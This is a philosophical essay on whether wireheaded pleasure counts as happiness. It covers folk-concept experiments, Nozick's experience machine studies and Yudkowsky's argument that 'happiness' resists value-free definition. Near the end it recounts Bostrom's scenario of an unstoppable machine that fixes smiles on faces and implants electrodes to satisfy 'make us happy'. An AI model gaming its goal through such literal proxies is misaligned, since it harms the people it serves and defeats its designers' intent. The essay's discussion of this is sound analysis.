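The definition still counts some wireheads as happy. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent with its estimates fixed low enough would be happy at every moment, although it would no longer act sensibly. Oscar doesn't need to act sensibly, and if a second device kept V at zero, perhaps by erasing his memory of each moment, he would score 10 for the rest of his life. Dopamine signals are closely linked to the temporal difference error in parts of the brain, so an electrode that drove those signals directly, instead of delivering a reward, might produce a sense of pleasant surprise that never wore off.

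### Smart's electrode operator

Under every definition so far, an observer with enough information about Oscar's mind could decide whether he is happy. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought this leaves something out. In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1973), he starts from the experiments on rats and imagines people of the future who work a few hours a week and spend their leisure switching on electrodes that give them the pleasures of eating, drinking and sex. Smart accepts that such an "electrode operator" would be contented and enjoy himself, but hesitates to call him happy.

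Smart's explanation is that "happy" is mainly descriptive but partly evaluative. To call someone happy is to say that they are contented and enjoy themselves, and also to express a favourable attitude towards that state. The speaker must be content at the prospect of both the other person and himself feeling that way.

On this account, two nurses who know everything about Oscar's mind can disagree about whether he is happy because they differ about what they would welcome. One would gladly change places with him. The other finds the idea horrible and refuses to call him happy, even if she expects to be perfectly content once she had the implant.

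Other evaluative theories set a standard that doesn't depend on the speaker. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles thinks that happiness is the satisfaction of desire, and Socrates asks him whether a man could be happy just by scratching an itch all his life. This man is an early version of the wirehead. Philippa Foot concludes that a Nazi who had overseen a death camp and escaped to Brazil could not really be happy, however much he enjoyed himself. Richard Kraut describes a man who wants above all to be loved and admired by his friends, and whose friends trick him into thinking that he is. Kraut denies that this man is happy, because his life does not contain what he most values.

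Foot would presumably deny that Oscar is happy, since happiness for her requires a kind of goodness that his life lacks. Kraut's answer would depend on what Oscar cares about, or used to care about. If he once wanted to raise his children, he has lost what he valued, even though he can no longer notice the loss.

Feldman suspects that only philosophers use "happy" in an evaluative sense, because theory has corrupted their feel for the language. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert agrees that the word refers to an experience. He thinks it makes sense to say that a man was happy after spending the day killing his parents.

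### What ordinary speakers mean

What "happiness" means is partly a question about how people use the word, so researchers have tested it. Haybron collected informal survey answers over several years and summarised them in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*. He found that "happy" was mainly a psychological term, while "happy life" was closer to wellbeing. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes one of his cases, a man who thinks his whole life is going well when it is actually a catastrophe. People said that the man was happy but did not have wellbeing.

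Later experiments seemed to show the opposite. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011) gave each participant one of four descriptions of a woman called Maria. In two, she was caring, with a loving family, good friends and meaningful projects. In the other two, she was vapid, with no real friendships and no goals beyond parties and social status. When Maria enjoyed her days, participants were much more willing to call her happy if she had the good life (a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations). When she felt terrible and thought her life a failure, they were equally willing to call her unhappy whichever life she had.

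Maria at her parties is the closest thing in these experiments to a wirehead, since she enjoys a life with very little in it. However, the 2014 summary of the study describes her as doing anything required to climb the social ladder in Los Angeles, so participants may have thought her ruthless as well as shallow.

The 2014 paper by Phillips and colleagues reports further experiments with ratings from 1 to 7. In one, 182 undergraduates read about a doctor called Richard who felt deeply fulfilled by his work, though it sometimes upset him. Their average agreement that he was happy was 4.63 when he treated war victims for the Red Cross and 3.54 when he experimented on prisoners in a Nazi camp. Participants might have imagined different feelings for the two Richards because their work was so different, so another 71 students all read the same story, about a gay man called Bruce who had grown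 up in a religious home. Those who thought his life immoral rated his happiness at 3.83, while those who did not rated it at 5.02, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much distress they thought he felt.

A further experiment tested whether judgments of a person's happiness depend on her own view of her life or on the observer's. Its 91 participants read about Sarah, a cheerful and satisfied nurse who gives sick children something that tastes like candy. In some versions she thinks it is medicine, and in others she knows it is pesticide. In some, a discovery ten years after her death shows that it did the opposite of what she intended. Participants rated her happier when she believed she was helping (6.67, compared with about 5.4), but what she had actually done made no significant difference. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao propose that, in ordinary usage, a person is happy when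 they have positive mental states that they ought to have. This is hard to apply to Oscar, who has no understanding of his life. Perhaps nobody ought to feel ecstatic about nothing in particular, but the experiment did not test that.

### Is morality part of the concept?

People might rate immoral characters as less happy for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of "happy". They might dislike attributing anything good to a villain, want to believe that the world is just, or doubt that villains feel good. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) ran five studies to test these explanations against the view that morality is part of the concept of happiness.

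In the first study, nearly 600 people, including 129 experts on happiness, read about characters with pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones and high life satisfaction. Even participants who saw a morally good and a morally bad version of the same character side by side rated the good one happier, by 6.48 to 5.63. The experts did not differ reliably from the other participants.

If people deny that villains are happy because they see happiness as a prize, moral character should affect their judgments less when they stop seeing it that way. In the second study, 125 people watched a short lecture on research that linked happiness either with benefits, such as creativity and good health, or with harms, such as selfishness and discrimination. The lecture on harms made people value happiness less, but moral character affected their happiness ratings just as much. In the third study, 201 people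 read about either a shallow liar or a white supremacist terrorist. The terrorist received the higher happiness rating, 5.74 to 5.23. Dislike alone does not easily explain this, and neither does any theory on which happiness simply rises with moral goodness.

The fourth study tested whether people doubted that the villains felt good. The 203 participants rated either whether a character "feels good" or whether the character "is happy". The character's morality made no difference to ratings of feeling good (6.60 against 6.57) but did affect ratings of happiness (6.59 against 5.87). The final study, with 400 people, compared moral failings with other misfortunes. With no information about feelings, participants rated people with terrible jobs or little money as much less happy than fortunate people. Once participants learned that these people felt good and were satisfied, the gap almost vanished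 (6.20 against 6.49). The gap between morally good and bad characters remained large (6.29 against 4.93).

Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues suggest that "happy" may be a dual character concept, with both a descriptive criterion and a deeper value. They compare it with "scientist". A physics professor who runs experiments but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, yet people may say that she is not truly a scientist. Similarly, people may agree that a villain feels everything a happy person feels and still deny that he is truly happy.

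Kneer and Haybron reanalysed the answers from people who had seen both versions of a character and found that 67 per cent had given the good and the bad version the same happiness rating. The whole average difference therefore came from a minority. About 80 per cent gave the same rating when the bad character was a nurse who poisoned children, but only 50 per cent did when he was an uncle who raped his niece. Participants who rated the uncle lower often wrote that he must be sick or secretly unhappy. Even a janitor who stole from students' lockers did worse than the nurse, apparently because he spent the money on alcohol and some participants took him for an alcoholic.

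So Kneer and Haybron looked for wrongdoing that a well-adjusted person might live with comfortably. One pair of characters was Simon, a slave owner in the American South in the early 1800s, and Bernard, a doctor in the same society. Both were cheerful, satisfied and untroubled, and both slept well. The other pair was a thirteenth-century warrior who tortured captives and a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and the bad character equally happy, and the bad characters' ratings averaged close to 6. When asked directly, about four in five also chose a definition of "happy" with no moral component. The participants had noticed the cruelty, since they rated the characters' morality very differently.

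In a larger study, Kneer and Haybron's *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024) asked 283 people whether characters like Simon were happy, were doing well and led a good life. Morality had a modest effect on the first two answers, which came from only about a quarter of participants, and a large effect on the third, about one standard deviation. Most participants would say that Simon was as happy as Bernard, but not that his life was as good. Their *Happiness and well-being* (2024) examined a similar division between internal and external conditions. In its experiments, learning that someone's friends or partner had deceived them affected participants' judgements of the person's wellbeing much more than judgements of their happiness.

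Together, the experiments suggest that most English speakers use "happy" descriptively, while a substantial minority give it some moral content. Phillips's group has good evidence that simple dislike doesn't explain the minority's answers. Its evidence against hidden distress as an explanation is less convincing, because a participant can agree that the uncle "feels good" and still suspect that he is deeply disturbed. The two sides may also not be arguing about a single concept. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao consider the objection that "happy" has one sense close to "pleasure" and another close to "wellbeing", and they accept that people sometimes use it in the first sense.

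If "happiness" combined good feelings with good character, ranking outcomes by happiness would be awkward. As Kneer and Haybron observe, "A is happier than B" might then mean that A feels better, that A behaves better, or both.

None of these experiments included a wirehead, and Oscar differs from most of their characters because he has done nothing wrong. His life is more like those of the characters with terrible jobs in lonely places, whom participants called happy once they knew how those characters felt. Most speakers would probably call Oscar happy too if they believed he felt wonderful and untroubled. But the responses to the stories about the uncle and the janitor show that people don't always believe what they are told about a character's feelings, and they might also doubt that a man who lies in bed all day with a wire in his head feels that way.

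## Whether happiness is the right thing to aim at

Suppose everyone agrees to call Oscar happy because he feels intense pleasure and no pain. They could still disagree about whether his state is the best one for him. A hedonist has to say that it is, provided no other life would give him more pleasure. Many people find that absurd, but the reasons for it are better than Oscar's case makes them seem.

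### The case for pleasure

Almost everyone agrees that pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. The John Templeton Foundation gives the example of someone who experiences little but extreme suffering from birth to death. Surely that person has not had a good life. A person with a toothache doesn't need a theory to know that the pain is bad. Other supposed goods are easier to doubt. If two friends never enjoy each other's company, and the friendship never comforts or helps either of them, it is hard to say what is good about it. Hedonists infer that friendship is good only because of the pleasure it brings.

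Most people feel that they want friendship for its own sake, but a hedonist can explain this too. If something reliably brings pleasure, people may come to want it without thinking about the pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to conflict with it.

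It also isn't obvious why the source of a pleasure should matter. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman says that joy from an electrode seems to him worth much less than joy from music or company. But he wonders whether people look down on the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to make lives worse. If the joy he values corresponds to some brain activity, careful stimulation could produce a purer and more intense version of it.

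Relief from suffering supports Kaufman's suspicion. Mayberg's first depressed patient felt a sudden calm, which was no less valuable to her because an electrode had produced it. If using an electrode doesn't make relief from misery less valuable, critics of wireheading need to explain why it would make pleasure less valuable.

On this view, Oscar has lost nothing that matters. He has no friends, but he doesn't miss them, and he feels better than friends ever made him feel. Kaufman imagines a charity that pays for poor people's implants, and thinks it might increase happiness more cheaply than the best charities that reduce suffering. Anyone who rejects this view has to name something worth having apart from how it feels.

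### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that there is such a thing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he describes a machine that can give its user any experience. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. In this version, users come out every two years. In *The Examined Life* (1989) Nozick made the choice permanent and added that users forget having entered. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

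Nozick's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the only thing that matters is how a life feels from the inside, people have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. People do have reasons to refuse it.
3. Therefore something matters besides how a life feels from the inside.

*Experience machine*, a set of reading notes, lists Nozick's reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank has no chance to be brave or generous. They also want contact with a deeper reality than a programmer's inventions. Nozick then imagines further machines to meet these demands, such as a transformation machine that would turn users into the sort of person they wanted to be. He thinks people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them.

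The argument threatens every theory on which only mental states matter, including those that don't single out pleasure. As Ben Bramble puts it in *Experience Machine* (2016), hedonism implies that a life in the machine would be the best life or tie for best. Even a tie is hard to accept if you think the novelist in the tank has missed out on something.

Nozick's machine and Oscar's implant both use electrodes, but they produce very different lives. The machine's user has plans, setbacks and apparent friends, and is wrong about nearly all of them. Oscar has pleasure and not much else. The implant doesn't deceive him into thinking he has written a novel.

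An objection to the machine can therefore fail to apply to the implant, and vice versa. Someone who dreads living under an illusion has a strong reason to refuse the machine, but that reason doesn't apply to the implant. The implant is worse for someone who values thought and variety, since the machine supplies both. A person might even believe that only experience matters and still choose the machine, because she thinks good experience includes more than pleasure. A hedonist can't give this reason, because hedonism ranks the machine and the implant equally if they give equal pleasure.

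### Testing the intuition

Nozick assumed that most people would refuse the machine. Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014) tested this on 79 people, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in. But many of those who refused gave reasons that have little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of them rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people. In a 2018 study, Löhr found mistakes of this kind among 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

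The refusals might also come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Readers of Nozick's story start outside the machine. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing the story, so that readers imagine they are already inside and must decide whether to leave.

Felipe De Brigard ran this test on students in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In his story, which the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the people in charge of the machine apologise for connecting the wrong person. They let the reader choose between going back to real life and staying connected and forgetting the conversation. Some students read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version had 24 respondents.

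Weijers objected that De Brigard had only reversed the bias, since the machine was now the status quo. He wrote a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now live permanently in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on everyone else and say which was best for Boris.

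In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Richard Rowland (2017) changes this story so that Boris will be equally happy whichever life he chooses.

| Researcher | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or live as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
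| Weijers | More pleasure for Boris in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Equal pleasure for Boris in either life | 10% |

De Brigard's prison version is the one most often quoted, as evidence that only 13 per cent of people would leave the machine. But anyone who wants to avoid prison has a good reason to stay, however much they value reality. In the Monaco version, half the students chose to leave, against the status quo, but this doesn't necessarily show that they valued reality, because a hedonist might also leave if the artist's life sounded more fun.

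Status quo bias accounts for only part of the difference between Nozick's story and the story of Boris. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes about 16 percentage points of the roughly 40-point increase to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's life evenly between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, but much of the original resistance seems to have come from how Nozick told the story.

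Even if most people choose the machine, they aren't necessarily hedonists. Rowland points out that people can value both reality and pleasure and think a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Such people would choose the machine for Boris, because his life in it is far more enjoyable than his real one. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of his 81 participants chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

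Rowland's test has a weakness that defenders of hedonism call the freebie problem. His participants had to choose one of the two lives and couldn't call them equally good. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should still pick the real life, because it has just as much pleasure and might have some extra value. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. This shows that few of them were convinced hedonists, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality. Weijers's result suggests that many would not give up much.

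### Friends, pills and pure pleasure

Part of what people value about reality may be the other people in it. Weijers's 2018 slides describe a tidier version of Nozick's experience machine story, set in 2062, in which the reader has already tried the machine and knows that it works. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place. Weijers then gave another 101 people a version in which their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and they would never meet again, inside or outside the machines. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

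In the second story, the family has already gone, so nobody has to leave them behind. The 26-point increase suggests that many people who choose reality do so to stay with particular people. That is a problem for hedonism if they care about being with their real friends, because the machine offers enhanced copies who would be better company. It is less of a problem if they worry about hurting their friends by leaving. Weijers told them to ignore this, but people find such instructions hard to follow.

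Even when they had no friends left outside and knew that the machine worked, 32 per cent refused it. Status quo bias may explain some of these refusals, since these readers also started in reality. But distrust of the machine and duty to others don't explain the refusals well, and it is reasonable to think that some of these people simply didn't want a false life.

Weijers also found that participants who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for how many he tested, so these results may be flukes. The link with depression makes sense, though, because a depressed person has less to lose by leaving their present life.

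*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) compares the machine with existing virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. However, people in Second Life meet real people, and they may care a lot whether their friends are real even if they don't care much whether the furniture is.

Few of these studies come close to wireheading. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered some people a pill instead of a machine. The pill was accepted by 53 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. It makes the user feel much better without replacing the world around her, so she can still see and recognise her friends. The pill is therefore closer than the machine to the higher voltage that the man in Tübingen asked for.

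Kelly Inglis's *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (2021) comes closest to Oscar. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a world where every sentient being lives in a machine that supplies a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

Weijers found that 42 per cent of participants accepted a rich simulated life, so Inglis's result suggests that people find bare pleasure much less attractive. The comparison is rough, because Weijers asked what was best for one person and Inglis asked about the future of every sentient being. Someone might think that Oscar's life is good for Oscar and still be horrified by a world in which everyone lives like him. Participants might also have imagined that unchanging pleasure would become boring, although the machine would by definition prevent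 this.

### The discovery pill

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion from a simpler example. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls hearing the futurist Greg Stock argue that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take one. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

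The pill leaves people in the world, unlike Nozick's machine. A scientist could take it at her desk, feel that she had just explained the origin of life when she hadn't, and go home to her family. Distrust of tanks and fear of abandoning other people can't explain why she would refuse it, but the lack of a real discovery could.

Yudkowsky accepts that people usually enjoy getting what they value, but he denies that the enjoyment is their only reason for wanting it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values the relief both for its own sake and because it lets him finish the article. In the same way, a scientist can value both the joy of discovery and the discovery itself. For all value to reduce to happiness, happiness would have to be the *only* consequence that mattered in every decision. This is a much stronger claim than saying that happiness always matters.

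His intuition is that full value requires both something real, such as a discovery or a work of art, and a person who enjoys it. He would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them.

On Yudkowsky's view, pleasure has its full value only when it is pleasure *in* something real, so more current will not supply what Oscar lacks. This differs from treating pleasure, truth and friendship as separate goods whose values add up, since enough pleasure could then make up for everything else. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much value pleasure keeps without a real object, so his view leaves open how bad Oscar's life is.

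One commenter doubted that the pill could work, because the scientist would search her memory for the achievement she was pleased about and find nothing. If this is right, the pill would have to give her a false belief along with the joy, which would make it a small version of Nozick's machine. Oscar's implant avoids this problem because his pleasure isn't about an achievement.

Another commenter argued that if Yudkowsky values discovery, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is still his final goal. But by this reasoning every possible goal counts as happiness, and even a man who gave up all pleasure to finish a proof would be pursuing it. If happiness were defined this broadly, the ministry's instruction to make people happy would mean only that the system should give people whatever they want, and the instruction would no longer favour the implant.

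### From what people want to what is good

Luke Muehlhauser turned this kind of reply into a question for neuroscience. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), he gives a two-step answer to people who think that all human action aims at pleasure, or that programmers could make a superintelligent AI safe by telling it to maximise pleasure.

He begins by offering them a machine that would give them "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for an abnormally long life. Scientists would launch them and the machine into deep space at close to the speed of light, so that nobody could interfere. Most people refuse, realising that they also want to visit Costa Rica and help the people they love.

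People can misjudge what they want, so Muehlhauser turns to the research that separates wanting from liking. Besides the dopamine studies, he cites an experiment with rats, which normally dislike high concentrations of salt. When the rats' bodies were short of salt for the first time, they wanted it at once, although they had never found it pleasant, so they could not have been pursuing a pleasure they remembered. Muehlhauser concludes that people desire more than pleasure, and that an AI that maximises pleasure would not be safe.

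His evidence counts strongly against the claim that all desire is for pleasure. Whether it counts against hedonism is less clear. One commenter set out the argument that Muehlhauser seems to have in mind:

1. People desire only pleasure for its own sake.
2. A safe AI should maximise whatever people desire for its own sake.
3. Therefore a safe AI should maximise pleasure.

The commenter agreed that Muehlhauser had refuted this, but doubted that it was the best argument for maximising pleasure. A hedonist can drop the claim about desire and say that people want many things but only pleasure is good for them.

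Muehlhauser's second step weakens his first. If wanting and liking can separate, people may not want a state they would like enormously. The woman with the thalamic electrode wanted a current that was ruining her life. Someone who turns down the pleasure machine could be making the opposite mistake, refusing something very good for him. His refusal is evidence of what he wants, but the research is a reason not to treat his wants as a guide to what would be good.

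Kaufman gives a more everyday example, in which a small child points at a hot coal and shouts "Want!" Giving her the coal would satisfy a strong preference, but nobody should do it because it would hurt her badly.

The same gap weakens Nozick's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most people value wealth, but that someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake. Likewise, reality isn't necessarily good for everyone just because most people choose it. A more careful argument treats the refusals as evidence. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) examines a version in which the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when told to ignore their responsibilities, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself. A critic of hedonism can then add that reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable.

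Weijers and Nicholls argue that clearer stories don't produce a vast majority for reality, and that changing the status quo shifts people's answers too much for the value of reality to be the best explanation. This is a good criticism of Nozick's original story, but it works less well against the people in Rowland's study who explained that reality matters in itself, or against Yudkowsky, who would refuse the pill after carefully considering how much fun it would be.

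A hedonist can try to explain these judgments away. True beliefs and real friends are usually useful, so people have learned to value them, and they can't easily stop when someone stipulates that a false life would be just as pleasant. This may well be partly true. But hedonism also relies on a judgment about value, that pleasure is good and pain is bad, so hedonists need a reason to trust this judgment and dismiss the others. Their best reason is that a person in pain seems to know directly that the pain is bad, whereas nobody who judges life in Nozick's machine has lived in it.

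Hedonism is therefore open to serious doubt but not refuted. The ministry faces a different problem, because its system would act on everyone, including people who want discoveries and real friends, while relying on a theory that most of them reject.

### Defenders of engineered happiness

Some writers think critics of wireheading have the wrong technology in mind. David Pearce wants to abolish suffering through biology rather than electrodes. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) uses "wireheading" to mean crude stimulation of the reward system. He argues that a rat pressing a lever for this stimulation is driven by wanting and is closer to misery than to bliss.

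Pearce himself proposes raising people's hedonic set-point, the level of mood they tend to return to after good and bad events, mainly by changing genes. He calls this paradise engineering. People would still work, argue and fall in love, but from a higher starting point and without needless misery in their ordinary experience. Some people already have unusually high set-points and live full lives, so he sees no reason to think that happiness of this kind requires a life like Oscar's.

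He has a good answer to the complaint that engineered happiness would not be real. Nobody chose their present happiness set-point. Natural selection fixed it by favouring genes that spread, whether or not their carriers enjoyed life. If a man who inherited a cheerful temperament is really happy, it is hard to see why his neighbour's happiness would be less real after a doctor gave him the same genes.

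Pearce also responds to critics who compare raising people's mood to an AI system scoring well on a proxy without achieving what its designers intended. They say good feeling is only a proxy for a flourishing life. Pearce replies that an AI system has an outside designer whose intention can differ from the score, but no designer set humans the goal of flourishing. He argues that pleasure is the organism's own evaluation of its state.

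This reply is weaker, because an evaluation can be wrong even if no designer is involved. A woman whose mood never fell might feel that all was well while her marriage and her health were failing. Pearce partly accepts this, since he warns that genetic changes must not damage the motives that keep people engaged with the world. He also agrees that flourishing involves achievement, relationships and knowledge, and says only that his proposal would leave them in place. A strict hedonist could not agree that these matter in themselves. In this essay, Pearce defends a happier version of ordinary life, which someone who thinks Oscar's life is a disaster could support.

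Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, uses "wirehead" much more broadly in *Wireheading Done Right* (2016). He applies it to beings who have changed their reward systems in order to be happy all the time, which would include Pearce's genetically happy people.

Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes fast euphoria, the excitement of stimulants or exercise, from slow euphoria, the relaxation of opioids or a hug. A third kind, spiritual euphoria, comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics. He thinks wireheading goes wrong when someone pursues one kind without limit. Drugs lose their effect and bring on withdrawal. He believes electrodes avoid both problems, though he relies on Pearce for this claim and the human cases offer little support for it. But electrodes can still lead people to neglect food, sleep and their children.

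His solution is to make each kind of euphoria lead to the next. Two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are highly motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. Each state becomes less rewarding over time and makes another easier to reach, so they never get stuck in one. They can also learn, make other people happy and earn a living.

This sounds far better than Oscar's life, but Gómez-Emilsson's reasons for preferring it are partly economic. He fears that people who can't compete will lose out to "pure replicators", beings that put everything into surviving and reproducing and don't care how anyone feels. He calls seeking a single kind of euphoria an "evolutionary dead-end". This economic argument would not apply to the ministry's patients, who don't have to compete because machines feed and wash them. He would have to rely instead on the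 freedom to explore different states of mind, which he also values. A hedonist would value that freedom only if it led to more pleasure.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that pleasure without variety could not be maximal, so a machine that maximized pleasure would have to supply a rich and changing world. If so, hedonism would recommend a life like Link's or one in Nozick's machine over Oscar's. But this depends on how brains work. If a constant current turned out to feel better than any variety of pleasures, the hedonist would have to recommend the current.

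Kaufman comes closer than Pearce or Gómez-Emilsson to accepting that result. By wireheading he means electrical stimulation of the brain, and he sees no real reason to discount the pleasure it gives. He imagines a society where people work for fifteen years, save up, and have themselves wired for permanent pleasure at 30, though a few refuse. If only happiness matters, a government could make those few much better off by operating on them by force, since their distress beforehand would be tiny compared with decades of bliss.

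Kaufman finds this repellent and wonders whether people's preferences also matter. But the example of the child with the coal shows that satisfying a preference can be wrong, and counting later preferences doesn't protect people who refuse the implant, because once they had it they might desperately want to keep it. He ends up unsure, and takes seriously the possibility that happiness is the right standard and his intuitions are wrong.

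A hedonist about wellbeing doesn't have to support forced surgery. She can believe that the implant would be best for the people who refuse it and also that they have a right to refuse. That right would have to come from another part of her moral theory, and an instruction that mentions only happiness leaves it out. People's happiness may not give the ministry's system a reason to merely offer the implant rather than force it on them.

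## Why a better definition does not settle the question

The ministry might try to avoid these problems by asking lawyers and psychologists to define happiness precisely enough to decide whether the implant counts, then giving the system that definition instead of the vague word. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this to fail. He argued that nobody can draw the boundaries of some words, including "happiness", without first deciding what matters, and he began with the example of poison.

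### When is a poison fatal?

Nobody could tell just by looking that hemlock and cyanide are poisons and that carrots and water are not. The difference is in what happens to a person who swallows them. Yudkowsky therefore suggests defining a substance as fatally poisonous if giving it to a human puts the human into the state called "dead". This definition needs refining, since a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, and so is drinking far too much water. But it looks like an ordinary scientific definition that anyone could check by experiment.

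Most people would call a poison that destroys one kidney dangerous but not fatal, because a person can live with the other kidney. But most would call a poison fatal if it destroyed nearly all of the brain, even if it left just enough for the body to keep breathing while a hospital fed it.

One poison destroys the kidneys and the other destroys the brain, but both leave the body breathing. A toxicologist could predict all their effects without deciding which to call "fatal". Yudkowsky concludes that people call only the brain poison fatal because they care much more about their brains than their kidneys. This label helps them choose, since anyone forced to drink one of the two should pick the kidney poison.

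A biologist might reply that death is a biological event, the point at which an organism stops keeping itself going. That is a good criterion, but it implies that the brain poison isn't fatal while the body is still breathing. The patient's family would probably want a different definition, and no experiment could show that they were wrong to want it.

Yudkowsky's last case is based on that of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who suffered severe brain damage in 1990. Her husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Suppose a poison puts someone in a similar condition, with much of her cortex turned to fluid. Tests could confirm that her DNA is human and that she can't solve a maths problem, but they would settle whether the poison has killed her only if people already agreed on which facts matter.

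Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. His main example is "true happiness". He argues that asking whether permanent stimulation of the pleasure centre is true happiness means asking whether it is a valuable kind of happiness. People will exclude a state they think is worth little, even if it closely resembles happiness in other ways.

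This argument is persuasive about "true happiness" but less so about "happy", which most speakers seem to use descriptively, as experiments on ordinary usage suggest. But a descriptive word would not give the ministry what it needs either.

### A dilemma for anyone writing the definition

Suppose the officials define happiness descriptively, as having more pleasure than pain. The system can apply this definition to Oscar, who easily meets it. But the definition doesn't settle whether Oscar's state is worth producing, and the officials may look at him and decide they never wanted it.

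So the officials try an evaluative definition, on which happiness is a pleasant state that is good for the person in it. If the system applied this correctly, it would never produce a pleasant state that did the patient no good. But it can't apply the definition to Oscar until someone tells it whether his state is good for him, which is the question the officials hoped the definition would answer.

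A gardener who buys a weeding robot has the same difficulty. She can give it a list of species to remove, which it can follow exactly, but the list may include the dandelions she likes. Or she can tell it to remove every unwanted plant, which is what "weed" means, but then it has to know which plants she wants. If she tells it to remove only the unwanted plants on the list, it can check the list by itself, but she still has to tell it which of those plants she doesn't want.

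This dilemma doesn't refute hedonism. A hedonist can adopt the descriptive definition and add that the state it describes is the only thing good in itself. But that claim comes from her theory of value, and someone who thinks Oscar's life is a disaster can accept the same definition.

### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar argument in 1903 about the word "good". If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it seems to be a real question, which people can answer either way. Moore thought the same would happen with any definition. If someone defined "good" as "what we desire to desire", for instance, people could still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. He concluded that "good" refers to something simple that nobody can define.

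According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, this "open question" argument also works for words such as "right" and "duty". Someone can agree that an action maximises pleasure and still ask whether it is right. Some philosophers continue to build theories of ethics on the argument, while others dismiss it as crudely fallacious. A common objection is that a question can seem open to people who don't know the answer. Water is H₂O, but people who had drunk it all their lives could still sensibly ask whether it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be pleasure.

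This objection does not resolve the dilemma about happiness. If goodness is pleasure, then hedonism is true and the implant does Oscar as much good as his pleasure suggests. But the officials would need some reason to believe this before relying on it, and defining "happiness" more precisely would not give them one.

Moore also wanted to show that goodness is not the same thing as pleasure or any other natural property. Yudkowsky's claim is about where people draw the boundaries of their words, and it doesn't require goodness to be indefinable. The question of value also comes up at different points in the two arguments. Moore's speaker identifies a pleasant state and then asks whether it is good. On Yudkowsky's view, someone who wonders whether Oscar is truly happy is already asking whether Oscar's state is good.

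### From smiles to happiness

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines programmers giving a series of instructions to a machine too powerful for anyone to stop. They first tell it "Make us smile", and it paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles. When they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers then stop asking for outward signs of happiness and ask for what they wanted all along: "Make us happy". The machine implants electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres.

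Bostrom adds that even electrodes would be an inefficient way to maximize pleasure. The machine could copy people's minds onto computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it forever at high speed. This would achieve the goal only if the copies counted as "us", so the programmers would have to define that word too.

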